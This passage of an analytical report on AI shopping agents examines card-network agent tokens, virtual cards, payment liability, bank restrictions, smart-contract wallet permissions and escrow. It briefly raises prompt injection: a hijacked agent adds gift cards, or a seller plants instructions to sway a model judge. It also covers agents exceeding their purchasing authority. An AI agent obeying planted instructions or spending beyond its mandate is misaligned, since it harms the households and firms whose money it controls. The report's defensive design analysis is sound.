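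Much also depends on the agent's company being honest and competent. It writes the instruction that Visa later checks, so later comparisons won't catch an error in that instruction. Visa requires agent companies to register and obtain its approval before moving from test data to live payments. But it lets an intermediary connect many agent companies under one registration for requesting tokens. The intermediary manages authentication for each company, so Visa relies on it to keep their customers and permissions apart.

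### Mastercard Agent Pay, and what was live in 2026

Mastercard announced its equivalent programme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. It also uses agent tokens, which Mastercard calls agentic tokens. Mastercard plans to use Verifiable Intent to carry the customer's conditions with a payment, so a finished Agent Pay could check a list of allowed payees and a total budget. Visa's published instruction has no field for a running total, and its only field for the seller is the preferred-merchant field.

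The networks differ more in their rulebooks. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* (2026), an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, found that by April 2026 Visa's core rules expressly covered purchases by agents. The rules require identity verification under the Intelligent Commerce specifications and use of the Visa-issued token. Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents, so lawyers had to infer how agent purchases were treated from older rules on stored cards and disputes. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April.

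Binding rules for agent payments arrived while most of the products were still in trials. Visa's product page describes Intelligent Commerce as still in development and deployment, and the 2025 developer guide is labelled a pilot release. In April 2026, Visa (2026) announced Intelligent Commerce Connect, a single connection that includes spend controls and handles other networks' cards. It was in pilot with Amazon's cloud business AWS and a few smaller companies. Visa says its Agentic Ready programme lets banks test agent payments with live cards and real merchants. When the programme reached Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May, Visa (2026) described its first phase as preparing issuers.

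In March 2026, Mastercard and the Spanish bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework (The Paypers, *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*, 2026). One successful payment shows that messages can get from the agent to the bank, but testing how well the spending limits hold would take many attempts to exceed them.

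### Virtual cards for company agents

Companies have had a simpler option in virtual cards, which are card numbers issued without a physical card. The issuer can give each one its own limit and check it at authorisation, so neither the shop nor the network has to support a new protocol for agents. This probably explains why products for company agents reached ordinary customers sooner than the networks' household schemes.

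Mercury, a fintech company for start-ups, launched Agent Cards in August 2026. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), a person creates the card, and an agent can then make purchases without approval for each one. The customer sets the budget, merchants and spending categories. Mercury declines anything outside those rules, and the agent cannot raise its own limit. Mercury's chief executive told Fast Company that customers had already been giving its ordinary virtual cards to agents. The new product mainly adds better controls and a separate spending record. Ramp, a rival, issues similar restricted cards for outside agents through a partnership with Visa.

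Rain, which provides card and stablecoin payments to other businesses, offers more settings. Its clients already had agents booking travel and buying software before it released its Agent Control Layer in beta in June. The Paypers (2026) reports that the product can restrict merchant categories, named merchants, amounts, payment frequency and card expiry, as well as the number of agent cards active at once and the combined spending of an operator's users. For transfers outside the card system, only a human administrator can change the terms.

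The last two settings on the list, the number of active cards and the combined total, matter because a limit on each card doesn't cap spending across all of them. A company that gives ten agents a $1,000 card each is exposed to $10,000 of spending, even if it thinks of its policy as a $1,000 limit. If an agent can also request new cards, a tight limit on each card does little to control spending unless the number of cards is limited too.

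An agent using a virtual card may hold an ordinary card number, and a thief who copies it can spend up to the card's remaining limit wherever its rules allow. Agent tokens are meant to fix this weakness. To use a stolen Visa agent token, a thief would also need the security code that Visa releases for a particular purchase. Restricting a virtual card to one shop makes it less useful to a thief, but doesn't stop fraudulent orders at that shop.

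### Single-use, single-merchant and recurring-budget cards

In September 2025 Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, introduced the shared payment token, a credential for a single purchase. It lets an agent pass on a customer's payment method without revealing the card number. The token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. A household's agent could request a new token for each basket, so the limit could closely match the order total and the token would be useless afterwards.

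The table applies three kinds of card to the household's limits. The split between the shops in the second row is just an example.

| Kind of card | Household's setting | Exposure | Work involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use | A new card for each order, with a $100 limit | $100 for each card | Somebody or some software must issue twelve cards a month |
| Single-merchant | $600 a month at the supermarket, $250 at the pharmacy and $150 at the pet-food seller | $1,000 a month, divided between the shops | Three cards to set up; moving money between them means changing two limits |
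| Recurring-budget | One card with $1,000 a month and a list of three shops | $1,000 a month, all of it possibly at one shop | One card to set up, and a statement to read |

Twelve single-use cards at $100 each come to $1,200, more than the household's monthly budget. The household would need a separate limit on the total across all its cards, or it could set each card to the price of the basket it pays for. Approving every new card by hand would bring back per-purchase approval, while if software issues the cards on request, the effective limit is whatever that software enforces.

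Single-use cards can also fail on some ordinary orders. If a shop sends goods in two parcels and charges for each, the second charge fails. Some online grocers ask the bank to approve more than the basket price because the weight of fruit or meat can change the bill, so a $95 basket could exceed the limit on a $100 card. A recurring budget with a higher cap on each payment would avoid these refusals but leave more money exposed. A single-merchant card seems the best fit for a company renewing one software subscription, because the seller stays the same and the charges repeat.

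### Why category lists are coarser than merchant lists

Each business that accepts cards has a merchant category code, a four-digit number for its main line of trade. A category list permits or blocks every business with certain codes. *Spend rules*, documentation from the card-processing company Highnote, gives the example of a card that pays only for fuel. In Visa's controls for company cards, one rule blocks all car-rental merchants. A category-group rule in those controls either allows or blocks every transaction in its group. If the company setting the rule doesn't choose between the two, the rule blocks, which is the safer default for limiting where money may go.

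A grocery category therefore admits thousands of shops that the household has never used, including any dishonest one that has obtained a grocery code. It also admits everything those shops sell. But a list of grocery and pharmacy codes can block sellers the household wants, and will refuse the pet-food seller if its code is for general online retail. The household would then be tempted to add the general retail category, which is far wider than one pet-food shop.

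A merchant list avoids most of this by identifying sellers individually, but somebody has to keep it accurate. One chain may use several identifiers for its branches and website, and a marketplace may take payment under its own name for thousands of independent sellers. Visa's *Getting Started* describes a separate service that restricts company cards to validated suppliers. The service uses a database to match the supplier a buyer has in mind to Visa's records, which suggests that a typed company name is not enough to identify a seller.

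Category lists are still useful when the principal can't know the seller in advance. A company whose agent books hotels in unfamiliar towns can permit the hotel category and cap each payment. With a list of approved hotels, a person would have to approve many of the bookings. For the household's three regular shops, a merchant list is better and takes little extra effort.

Velocity limits are common on cards, but the provider often sets them for its own purposes. *Visa USD card risk rules decline reasons*, a help page for one card programme, describes fraud rules that decline more than two online payments in five minutes or more than eleven in 24 hours. An agent that ordered from the household's three shops within five minutes would have its third payment refused, even though the mandate allowed all three. A principal who sets a payment frequency through a service such as Rain's should also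 check the issuer's limits, because payments can otherwise fail for reasons that don't appear in the agent's own rules.

### What the issuer cannot see

The authorisation request normally contains a total and a seller but no list of goods, so the issuer can't tell $70 of groceries from a $70 gift card bought at the same supermarket. Some company-card payments include item details. *VISA Commercial Card Data Requirements*, a payment vendor's guide, lists product codes, quantities and unit prices among the fields. But merchants usually submit this data with the settlement record, after the issuer has approved the payment, so a company can use it to find a bad purchase but not to prevent one.

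Visa's agent programme could provide the list of items earlier. When an agent asks for a credential, its company can include product names, quantities and prices, but doesn't have to. If prompt injection has led the agent to put gift cards in the basket, its account of the basket is not strong evidence of what is there. The shop's signed checkout, as in AP2, would be better evidence, since the shop knows what it is about to send.

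*AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives a corporate example of this problem. A firm approves a renewal with a named supplier, and its agent finds a cheaper quote from a different seller. Buying the cheaper product would stay within the card's limit but exceed the agent's purchasing authority, because the firm approved the named supplier and may have reasons, such as a security review, for not wanting another.

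A single-merchant card would stop this purchase. The objection is harder to answer if the agent stays with the approved supplier but accepts a three-year contract when the firm wanted one year, or buys twenty user licences when the firm needed ten that each cost twice as much. The seller and the total match what the firm expected, so no ordinary card rule can distinguish the purchase from the one the firm wanted.

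The firm could address this with an item-level mandate that lists the identifier of the one-year product and a quantity of ten, which the supplier's checkout would have to match. This works well for renewals, where the firm knows what it is buying, but much less well for open-ended tasks such as "find us a better supplier", where the firm wants the agent to choose. As with AP2, it also relies on the seller to run the check honestly.

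The other reply is to ask a person to approve purchases above some threshold. Firms already do something similar with people. PYMNTS cites a survey in which 57% of chief financial officers reported requiring two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. But the cheaper quote is less likely to trigger a price threshold than the original renewal was. The triggers that Thoughtworks proposes, such as a new supplier or a long contract, suit this case better. Software in the company's purchasing system can detect such changes if it has the order details, which the card issuer usually lacks.

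### Who pays for a purchase outside the instructions

If an agent buys something the household did not want, the first question under US law is whether the household authorised the payment. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, giving the agent the means to pay counts heavily towards authorisation. Under Regulation E, which governs debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account, a consumer who supplied the credentials is presumed to have authorised the transfer, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. That changes once the consumer has told the bank that the agent no longer has permission. A household whose agent misbehaves should therefore contact its bank as well as delete the app.

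Under Regulation Z, which governs credit cards, a payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from the cardholder, implied authority follows from the arrangement, and apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct led others to assume it. According to Mondaq's alert, this is arguably broad enough to cover an agent that exceeds its instructions. But cardholders may still dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The issuer must investigate reasonably and then credit the customer, and the merchant usually bears the loss.

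Suppose the agent spends $90 on the wrong dog food. If it paid by debit card, the household would probably have to ask the shop for a refund or make a claim against the agent's company. If it paid by credit card, the household could refuse the delivery and open a dispute, though its case wouldn't be strong because the shop sent what the agent ordered. The alert warns merchants to expect such claims from customers who regret what an agent bought.

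Businesses have less protection. State law on commercial payment orders and wire transfers lets a bank and its customer agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the customer is generally bound by a payment it did not authorise. This rule covers transfers from a company's account, not card purchases, but many company agents will make both.

These rules divide the loss mainly between the customer, the bank and the merchant. Whether the agent's company owes the customer anything depends on their contract and on general legal principles that courts would have to apply case by case. The evidence would be what the user asked for, what the agent understood and what records survive. A signed limit helps show what the user asked for. If the household set a $100 cap and the agent's company let through $140, the breach is easy to show. It is not easy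 to show that the agent should have known the household already had coffee.

Card network rules add duties but do not settle who pays for a disputed purchase. Mondaq's alert says that Visa requires agent providers to register, authenticate the user's instruction, apply controls that match the instruction's scope and keep transaction records. A provider that complies avoids penalties from Visa, but its customers can still make claims against it. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a vendor's newsletter and so a weaker source, adds that cardholders must acknowledge their responsibility. It also reports finding no dispute code for agents in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, so a customer whose agent misunderstood an instruction must file the dispute under a category designed for something else.

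American Express has gone further by committing to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, The Paypers reports. The value of this commitment depends on how American Express defines an error, but it at least spares the customer an argument about implied authority. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney, speaking at a banking conference in November 2026, proposed that AI providers bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This was a panelist's opinion rather than a rule, but it would place the loss on the party best able to improve the agent.

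### Banks that turn agents away

In October 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched its personal AI assistant, Muse, several large US banks acted against agents that log in with customers' own passwords. Such an agent can do anything in the account that the customer can, and the bank cannot set a separate limit for it. According to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), four institutions acted within about a week, though their policies differed.

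JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab block such agents. Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November allow them at the customer's own risk and treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised. JPMorgan's terms from January 2027 also treat everything an agent does as authorised if the customer gave it access. Under such terms, a customer who told an agent to spend no more than $100 would have little basis for a claim against the bank if the agent spent more.

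Bank of America is also limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). The bank wants a person to approve money leaving an account, which rules out standing mandates for such payments, even those with tight caps.

The banks have good security reasons for refusing password logins, but they also have money at stake. Agents could move idle deposits to accounts that pay interest, and one economist estimates that having to pay 3% on such balances would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. There is little evidence so far that agents have harmed customers. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week to move money. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of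 customers losing money in the activity that prompted the restrictions.

The announced blocks apply to bank account logins, so an agent with a virtual card or an agent token could still shop. Many of the banks also let approved services read balances without moving money. According to Mondaq's alert, banks may also restrict how agents use their cards. A household's agent could then no longer shop with them, however carefully the household had set its limits.

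### Walmart's agent profiles

Walmart took a more welcoming approach, announcing Agent Profiles on 21 October 2026 for introduction in November. A customer registers each AI assistant as a separate profile within a Walmart account. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, the customer can approve every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. It is unclear from the report whether the limit applies to each order or to all orders combined. If a $100 limit applied only to each order, there would be no cap on what the agent could spend in a month.

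CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that customers can see the agent's purchases separately from their own and withdraw its access at any time, and that Walmart bars agents from card data. This is better than giving an agent the password to a shop account with a stored card, as Fowler had to do with Operator. iProUP's *Walmart lanza agentes de IA que podrán hacer las compras* adds that Walmart's returns policy still applies when an agent makes a mistake. If an agent buys the wrong dog food, a refund from the shop is likely to be quicker than a dispute with a bank.

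Because Walmart runs the checkout, it can see every item in the basket, which a card issuer normally can't. It could let a household exclude gift cards or require approval for any electronics purchase. The controls it announced cover the amount and the need for approval, and a retailer has little commercial reason to help customers buy less. A profile also applies only at Walmart's own shops. If the household's pharmacy and pet-food seller introduced similar profiles, the household would have three separate limits and would still need a card or bank account with a $1,000 cap to keep its total spending at the three within one monthly budget.

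## Smart-contract wallets, session keys and escrow

A card limit works because a bank can decline the payment. An ordinary account on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, has no bank to do this, and the network accepts any payment signed with the account's private key. Fluent's developer documentation page *EIP-7702* describes the original kind of account on Ethereum, a leading blockchain for programmable payments, as a single key with no custom logic. If the household kept $5,000 in such an account and gave its agent the key, the agent, or a thief who copied the key, could send all of it to anyone in one payment.

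The household could open a second account, top it up with $1,000 a month and give the agent only that account's key. This caps the loss at the balance and needs no special software, but the agent could still send the whole $1,000 to a stranger. Controlling recipients, payment sizes or dates requires a program that checks each payment before the money moves. Ethereum can run such programs, called smart contracts. Every computer that maintains the ledger repeats their calculations, so no single company can skip the check.

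### Token allowances

The household would probably hold its money in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. USDC and most other tokens on Ethereum follow a standard called ERC-20, and each token's contract records who owns how much. The standard's `approve` function was an early way to delegate part of an account and is still common. The holder names a spender and an amount, and the spender can then transfer up to that amount in total from the holder's tokens.

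The household gives the agent an allowance of $1,000 but keeps its own key, and the agent signs with a different one. When the agent pays the supermarket $70, the token's contract reduces the allowance to $930. A transfer of $940 would then fail, whatever led the agent to request it.

An allowance caps only the total the spender can transfer. It doesn't cap individual payments, refill each month or expire, and it doesn't limit which shops can be paid, because the spender picks the recipient of each transfer. The household has to grant a new approval every month to provide a fresh $1,000. Many apps avoid these interruptions by asking for an unlimited allowance, which removes the only limit the function offers.

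Zhang and colleagues describe newer approvals, such as Permit2, that the holder grants by signing a message instead of sending a transaction. These approvals allow finer control over each transfer and are easier to renew each month. But a household that wants all its limits checked together needs a program in the account itself.

### How a smart-contract wallet checks a payment

*ERC-4337* (Ethereum Improvement Proposals) is the main Ethereum standard for accounts that contain their own code for checking transactions. Under this standard, a grocery payment would go through five steps.

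1. The agent prepares a request called a UserOperation. It names the household's wallet and the action, here a $70 payment to the supermarket, and the agent signs it with its own key.
2. A bundler, an operator that collects such requests, tests the request and drops it if it fails. Otherwise, the bundler packs it with others into one ordinary transaction.
3. The transaction calls the EntryPoint, a contract shared by many wallets. The EntryPoint calls the validation function in the household's wallet.
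4. The wallet's code checks the signature and any other rules its developer has included. If the check fails, the EntryPoint must skip the request.
5. If the check succeeds, the EntryPoint calls the wallet a second time and the wallet makes the payment.

The household doesn't have to trust the bundler with its limits, because the signature covers the whole request. A dishonest bundler could delay a payment but not change the amount or the recipient. Each request also has a serial number that works only once, so a copy would fail. A hijacked agent could still sign five new requests, and only a rule on totals or frequency would stop those.

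A wallet can also give the EntryPoint the earliest and latest times at which a request is valid. A latest time of zero means no end date, so a developer who leaves the field empty creates a permission that never expires. AP2 also makes expiry optional.

ERC-4337 specifies when the check happens, but each wallet defines what is checked. *ERC-4337* (Lee, 2026), a retrospective by a developer who spent years building such wallets at ZeroDev, lists the meaning of permissions among the matters the standard leaves out. A wallet with a monthly budget and a list of shops can comply with the standard, and so can one with no spending limits.

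These wallets originally required a new account at a new address, so the household would have had to move its money there. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way for an existing account to point to wallet code and behave like a smart-contract wallet from then on. One aim was to let people issue weaker keys, such as one that can spend tokens but not ether (Ethereum's own currency), or one that can spend at most 1% of the balance per day. An agent that took 1% of the remaining balance every day would remove about 26% in 30 days.

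The code that the account points to has unrestricted access to the account, so Buterin and colleagues want wallet companies to audit that code and never let an outside app propose code. The original private key also keeps working, according to documentation from Safe, a wallet developer. The household's limits would restrict the agent's new key but not the original, so the household has to keep the original where the agent can't read it.

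### The life of a session key

The agent's software first generates its own key, called a session key, which can't yet move the household's money. The software then asks the household's wallet for permission. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard form for this request. The request specifies the blockchain, the session key's address, the type of permission and the amount, and it may add rules such as an expiry date. The wallet displays the request, and the household approves or rejects it.

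The wallet may grant a different permission from the one the app requested. Isailovic and colleagues let the wallet reduce or increase the amount to suit the user, unless the app has marked the request as not adjustable. In their sample, the app forbids adjustment, yet the wallet's reply grants 65,536 times the requested allowance and marks the permission as adjustable. These are surely placeholder values, and the larger one just has four extra zeros in hexadecimal. The sums are tiny, but a developer should still compare the reply with the request, and a household should read the amount it is approving.

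Expiry is the only rule the proposal defines in full, and an app can leave it out. Wallet companies supply the other conditions. MetaMask, a widely used Ethereum wallet, calls its conditions caveat enforcers. In the example from MetaMask's *Delegation*, Alice lets Bob spend up to $100 of her USDC in total. MetaMask's *Get granted permissions* also shows a periodic token permission, which is closer to the household's monthly budget than an AP2 budget that never refills.

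To use a MetaMask permission, the agent follows a procedure that McPeck, Finlay and colleagues (2024) proposed in *ERC-7710*. It sends the permission and the intended payment to a contract called the Delegation Manager. That contract checks the permission and, if it is valid, calls the household's wallet. The wallet makes the payment from the household's account, so the agent never has to hold the $1,000.

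McPeck and colleagues standardise the call to the Delegation Manager but not the format of the permission inside it. So an agent could use the same call with several wallets, but one Delegation Manager might not be able to read a list of three shops written for another. The wallet's owner must also trust the Delegation Manager completely, because that contract can make the wallet act.

A session key lasts until it expires or the household revokes it. ERC-7715 includes commands for revoking a permission and for listing those still active, but the proposal doesn't specify how a wallet makes a revocation effective. The agent may hold a signed copy of the permission, which would still work if the wallet only deleted its own. Dynamic's *EIP-7710 MetaMask delegation*, a wallet vendor's guide, describes a workflow in which the household signs the permission without sending a transaction and the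 agent presents it later. To be sure the permission is cancelled, the household has to record the cancellation on the blockchain, and the agent can keep paying until that transaction goes through.

Dynamic also offers delegations with no restrictions and reserves them for trusted settings, such as "agent wallets you control". That example is doubtful, because controlling the key to an agent's wallet gives no control over what the agent will do after it reads a malicious web page.

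### The household's limits as code

Suppose all three shops accept USDC. The household's permission runs for six 30-day periods, from 1 November 2026 to 30 April 2027. In the pseudocode below, a failed `require` test stops the payment and undoes any changes.

```
policy:
    agent_key    = the session key's address
    token        = USDC
    max_payment  = 100
    max_period   = 1000
    period       = 30 days
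    recipients   = {supermarket, pharmacy, pet_food_seller}
    start        = 1 November 2026
    expiry       = 30 April 2027
    revoked      = false

stored values:
    current_period = 0
    spent          = 0

pay(signer, recipient, amount):
    require revoked == false
    require signer == agent_key
    require start <= now and now < expiry
    require recipient is in recipients
    require 0 < amount and amount <= max_payment

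    n = whole number of periods since start
    if n > current_period:
        current_period = n
        spent = 0

    require spent + amount <= max_period
    spent = spent + amount
    transfer amount of token to recipient
```

A $70 payment to the supermarket passes every test and raises `spent` by 70. Twelve such orders come to $840 and leave $160 for the rest of the period. A $140 order fails the payment-size test, but the household can still pay for it with its own key.

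The function only lets the agent transfer tokens. If the agent could call any function of the USDC contract, it could use `approve` to give a stranger an allowance over the household's tokens. The stranger's transfers would then go through the token's contract, bypassing the household's tests. A policy that checks the amount and the token but not the type of action is therefore incomplete.

The function also checks the total and updates it in one step. Under ERC-4337, the EntryPoint validates all the requests in a batch before it executes any of them. If a wallet checked the budget during validation but recorded spending only during execution, two $60 payments in the same batch could both pass with only $100 left.

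Units can cause errors here, as in AP2. USDC's smallest unit is a millionth of a dollar, so real code would store the $100 cap as 100,000,000. Because the allowance refills at the start of each period, an agent could also spend $1,000 at the end of one period and another $1,000 minutes later. A rolling 30-day window would prevent this, but the wallet would have to store the date and amount of each recent payment.

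The recipient list contains blockchain addresses instead of shop names. If the pharmacy changes its address, the household's orders from it fail until the household updates the list. If the pet-food seller collects money through a payment company that uses one address for thousands of sellers, listing that address allows payments to all of them. Marketplaces cause the same problem for merchant lists on cards.

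### Where the check runs and what it can express

Zhang and colleagues sort designs by where the code holds spending authority and compare how much a policy can express. They divide policies into those that control which functions an agent may call, those that limit transactions, and those that depend on history or context. The table applies both comparisons to the household and adds software that holds the key and checks requests before signing.

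| Where the check runs | What the household could express | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A contract between the agent and the functions it calls | "The agent may reorder but not withdraw" | Amounts and totals, unless the developer adds them |
| The token's contract | A total for one spender | Recipients, payment size, refills and expiry |
| A smart-contract wallet | All the household's limits, including a monthly total | The goods, and any key with wider powers |
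| Signing software outside the blockchain | All the household's limits, with a request for approval when one fails | Any way for the agent to reach the key directly |

Zhang and colleagues group token allowances with transaction limits, though an allowance is a running total. A smart-contract wallet is more useful than an allowance because it can combine that total with other conditions. It can also keep separate totals for several agents, which a shared key cannot do.

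*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol of the kind in the table's last row. It makes eight checks before signing: the size of the payment, the time, the recipient's address, the blockchain, the type of action, whether this is the first payment to the recipient, the minimum balance and the budget. A payment that fails a check goes to the person's phone for approval. For the household, this is more convenient than a contract that simply rejects the $140 order, and the check on first payments would help whenever the household adds a shop.

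The signing software extracts the recipient and amount from the transaction itself instead of relying on the agent's description, and it never signs data it cannot read. Wang acknowledges that this protection fails if the agent can reach the signing function by another route. The blockchain verifies the signature, not whether the payment was checked before signing. The household would then have an ordinary key, whose safety depends on how well the software isolates it.

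Wang hypothesises that the checks would automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while blocking or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones. These figures are targets, and Wang sets out a plan for testing them. Even if the protocol met them, up to one in ten unauthorised payments could go through without a person seeing it, so the household would still depend on its spending caps.

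### How settled the standards are

Several wallets already use the ERC-7715 request format. MetaMask is one, and TokenPocket's *Request Execution Permissions* documents the format for apps and agents. Eco's *ERC-7715 session keys*, a vendor's explainer and so a weaker source, reports that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase shipped permissions based on ERC-7715 in its Smart Wallet in 2024. Isailovic and colleagues created the draft only in May of that year, so Coinbase would have built on an early version, and an app written for the current text might need changes to work with Coinbase's wallet.

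Ethereum's developers may build some of this into the network itself. According to *Building on Ethereum in 2026*, the proposal EIP-8141 would let an account set its own validation rules without the EntryPoint or bundlers. The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 9* (2026) reports heated debate over the proposal and no agreement on how to implement it.

| Standard or product | What it provides | Status in 2026 |
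|---|---|---|
| ERC-4337 | Validation by the wallet before each payment | Final |
| EIP-7702 | Wallet code for existing accounts | Live on Ethereum since the Pectra upgrade |
| ERC-7710 | A standard way to use a delegated permission | Draft in April |
| ERC-7715 | A standard way to request a permission | Draft in April |
| EIP-8141 | Validation rules built into the network | Under consideration for the Hegotá upgrade in April |
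| MetaMask permissions | Delegations with conditions, including periodic token permissions | Available to apps through MetaMask's browser extension |
| Coinbase permissions | Session keys for apps | Shipped in 2024, according to Eco |

The two drafts are the most important for moving a household's limits from one wallet to another. Until they are final, a developer who supports both MetaMask and Coinbase may have to write and test the same three-shop policy twice.

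Lee cites a count of about 1.22 billion requests from smart-contract wallets, called UserOperations, sent from 62.9 million account addresses. But someone other than the user paid the network fee for roughly 90–99% of the monthly volume over the preceding year, and one blockchain, World Chain, accounted for about two-thirds of all requests. Companies have mainly used these wallets to hide fees from their customers. Lee calls session keys a narrow but durable success where repeated signing had become a bottleneck, and writes that fine-grained permissions still need a product that makes their value clear. ZeroDev sells this kind of infrastructure, so Lee's admission is fairly credible. Agents that spend money could become that product, but Lee's figures don't show that they have.

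### Escrow

A wallet policy limits how much the agent pays and to whom, but the seller can still take the money and deliver nothing. Zhang and colleagues find this weakness in x402, a protocol in which a web service asks for payment and provides the data or service only once the payment is final on the blockchain.

Escrow holds the payment until the seller delivers. For example, the household's agent might order from another company's agent a $40 monthly meal plan suited to a family member with diabetes.

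1. The two agents agree on the price, the work, the deadline and who will judge the result. In Wang's protocol, both sign the same record, so neither can change the terms alone.
2. The household's wallet sends $40 to an escrow contract, which holds it. The wallet's policy checks this payment like any other.
3. The seller's agent delivers the plan, or records a hash of it on the blockchain and sends the file separately.
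4. The evaluator named in the terms accepts or rejects the plan.
5. The contract releases the $40 to the seller after an acceptance, or refunds it to the household after a rejection.
6. If the seller delivers nothing by the deadline, the household can reclaim the money.

If the seller disappears, a household using escrow loses only the use of its $40 until the deadline, rather than the $40 itself. The contract also needs a rule for an evaluator who never responds. An automatic refund would let a buyer who is also the evaluator keep the plan and get the money back by not responding, while an automatic release would let a seller submit a blank page and get paid if nobody checks it before the deadline.

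Who evaluates the work largely determines whom escrow protects. A buyer who judges it can reject a good meal plan to avoid paying, and a seller who judges it can approve a useless one. An independent evaluator costs money and may be careless or take a bribe. A program can test whether a file arrived on time and contains 30 dinners, but not whether the meals suit a person with diabetes. A language model could attempt that judgement, but the seller could plant instructions in the plan to make the model approve it.

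Some designs try to work without a judge. Wang points to dual-deposit escrow, proposed by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, in which the buyer and the seller each put down a deposit that they can lose if they cheat. This discourages cheating, but it ties up more money than the price of the goods, and an agent on a small budget may not have enough.

Zhang and colleagues describe a tighter design called A402, which uses linked signatures to make the payment final only when the seller releases a secret that depends on having performed the service. This suits a computation or a data query. It prevents the seller from being paid without running the job, but a correct run can still return a poor answer. An alternative in their survey leaves the payment unchanged. It also needs a judge, but only to settle disputes afterwards, and insurance covers some of the losses.

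Escrow also complicates the household's other limits. The wallet treats the escrow contract as the recipient, so once that contract is on the allowlist, the agent can pay any seller who uses it. The household could avoid this by having the wallet check the seller's address in the escrow terms instead. Refunds need a rule too. In the pseudocode above, `spent` never goes down within a period, so a refunded $40 would still count against the month's budget.

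Escrow is probably not worth the trouble for purchases of a few cents, because the agent can pay for one item, check it and stop buying from a seller who cheats. Escrow makes more sense for a $40 order from an unknown seller, provided that someone competent is willing to judge whether the seller fulfilled an order that small.

### The costs of enforcement by code

A mistake in a wallet's code can expose the whole account before anyone notices, whereas a bank that misconfigures a card limit can correct it and refund the customer. Buterin and colleagues warn that badly written wallet code may let an attacker take nearly complete control. For instance, if the code doesn't require a signature covering the payment's amount and recipient, whoever forwards the payment could change them.

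Upgrades carry a similar risk. If a household switches to new wallet code that stores its data in the same places as the old code, the new code could misread the old data and start the month's spending record at a meaningless number. Buterin and colleagues recommend storage methods that avoid this problem, but few households could verify that their wallet uses one. Isailovic and colleagues accept that users ultimately have to trust their wallet software, so even when code enforces the spending limit, users still have to trust the company behind the wallet.

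If the household loses the only key to an ordinary account, it loses the money. A smart-contract wallet can make recovery possible, for example by letting two relatives jointly approve a replacement key. But anyone who can replace the main key can also remove every spending limit, so the household has to choose those relatives carefully.

Nobody can normally reverse a blockchain payment, and USDC offers no equivalent of a credit-card dispute, so the household can only ask the shop for a refund. Escrow gives the household a short period to object, which ends when the contract releases the money.

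The wallet also has no more information about the goods than a card issuer does, since its code can read only a token, an amount and an address. The household could require the shop to sign a list of items, as in AP2, and have the wallet check the list. Other facts, such as whether a parcel arrived, would have to come from an oracle, a service that reports outside events to a contract, and a false delivery report would still release the money. Gong lists the integrity of oracles among the risks that blockchain automation leaves open, along with faulty code and poor handling of keys.

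Zhang and colleagues identify loss of privacy as another drawback. Public transaction histories show whom an account pays and when, so anyone who connected the household to its address could see every payment to the pharmacy. AP2 and the card networks keep such records among the companies involved. Wang's protocol uses a new address for each transaction to hide the pattern, but moving the money back to the main account links the addresses again.

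For an agent that buys from three familiar shops, a card with a monthly limit seems the better choice, because the shops already accept it and a credit card comes with dispute rights. A smart-contract wallet is better suited to an agent that buys data from unfamiliar sellers in payments of a few cents. Zhang and colleagues argue that card networks handle such payments poorly because each payment needs its own authorisation. Disputing one of these purchases would rarely be worth the time, and the household could keep just $20 in the wallet so that it would lose no more than that even to a serious bug.

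## Rules for changing a limit once it is set

Limits that suit the household in November may not suit it in March if prices rise, the pharmacy closes or somebody tires of approving $140 orders by hand. The protection they give depends on who can loosen them, what proof that person must give and how fast the change takes effect.

### Three ways to loosen a limit

The household can change a limit by editing the permission it has already given, such as by raising the monthly budget from $1,000 to $1,500, or by issuing a second permission and leaving the first in place. The company behind the product can also make changes for every customer, either to the limits its set-up screen suggests or to the rules on who may edit them.

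Editing a permission and adding a second one can look the same to the household, but they leave the agent with different amounts to spend. Suppose the agent has spent $900 of a $1,000 monthly budget. If the household edits the budget to $1,500, the agent has $600 left. If the household signs a second permission with a $1,500 budget, the agent has $1,600 left, $100 under the old permission and $1,500 under the new one.

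A provider that changes its suggested budget changes the limit for every new customer who accepts it, without any of them deciding on the change. If 100,000 new customers accept the monthly budget suggested at set-up, raising it from $1,000 to $1,200 increases the total their agents can spend by $20 million a month.

The table compares AP2, Rain and Provable Authority with Dakota, a platform that businesses use to hold and send stablecoins.

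| Design | Who can loosen a limit | Proof | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user, by approving a new mandate | Authentication such as a fingerprint | When the agent receives the new mandate |
| Dakota | Anyone with a recognised key other than the agent's | One signature | Immediately |
| Rain, for transfers outside the card system | A human administrator | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch |
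| Provable Authority | A person with authority to delegate | A verified identity and a record of that authority | At the next check of a payment |

### Dakota's rules for amending a mandate

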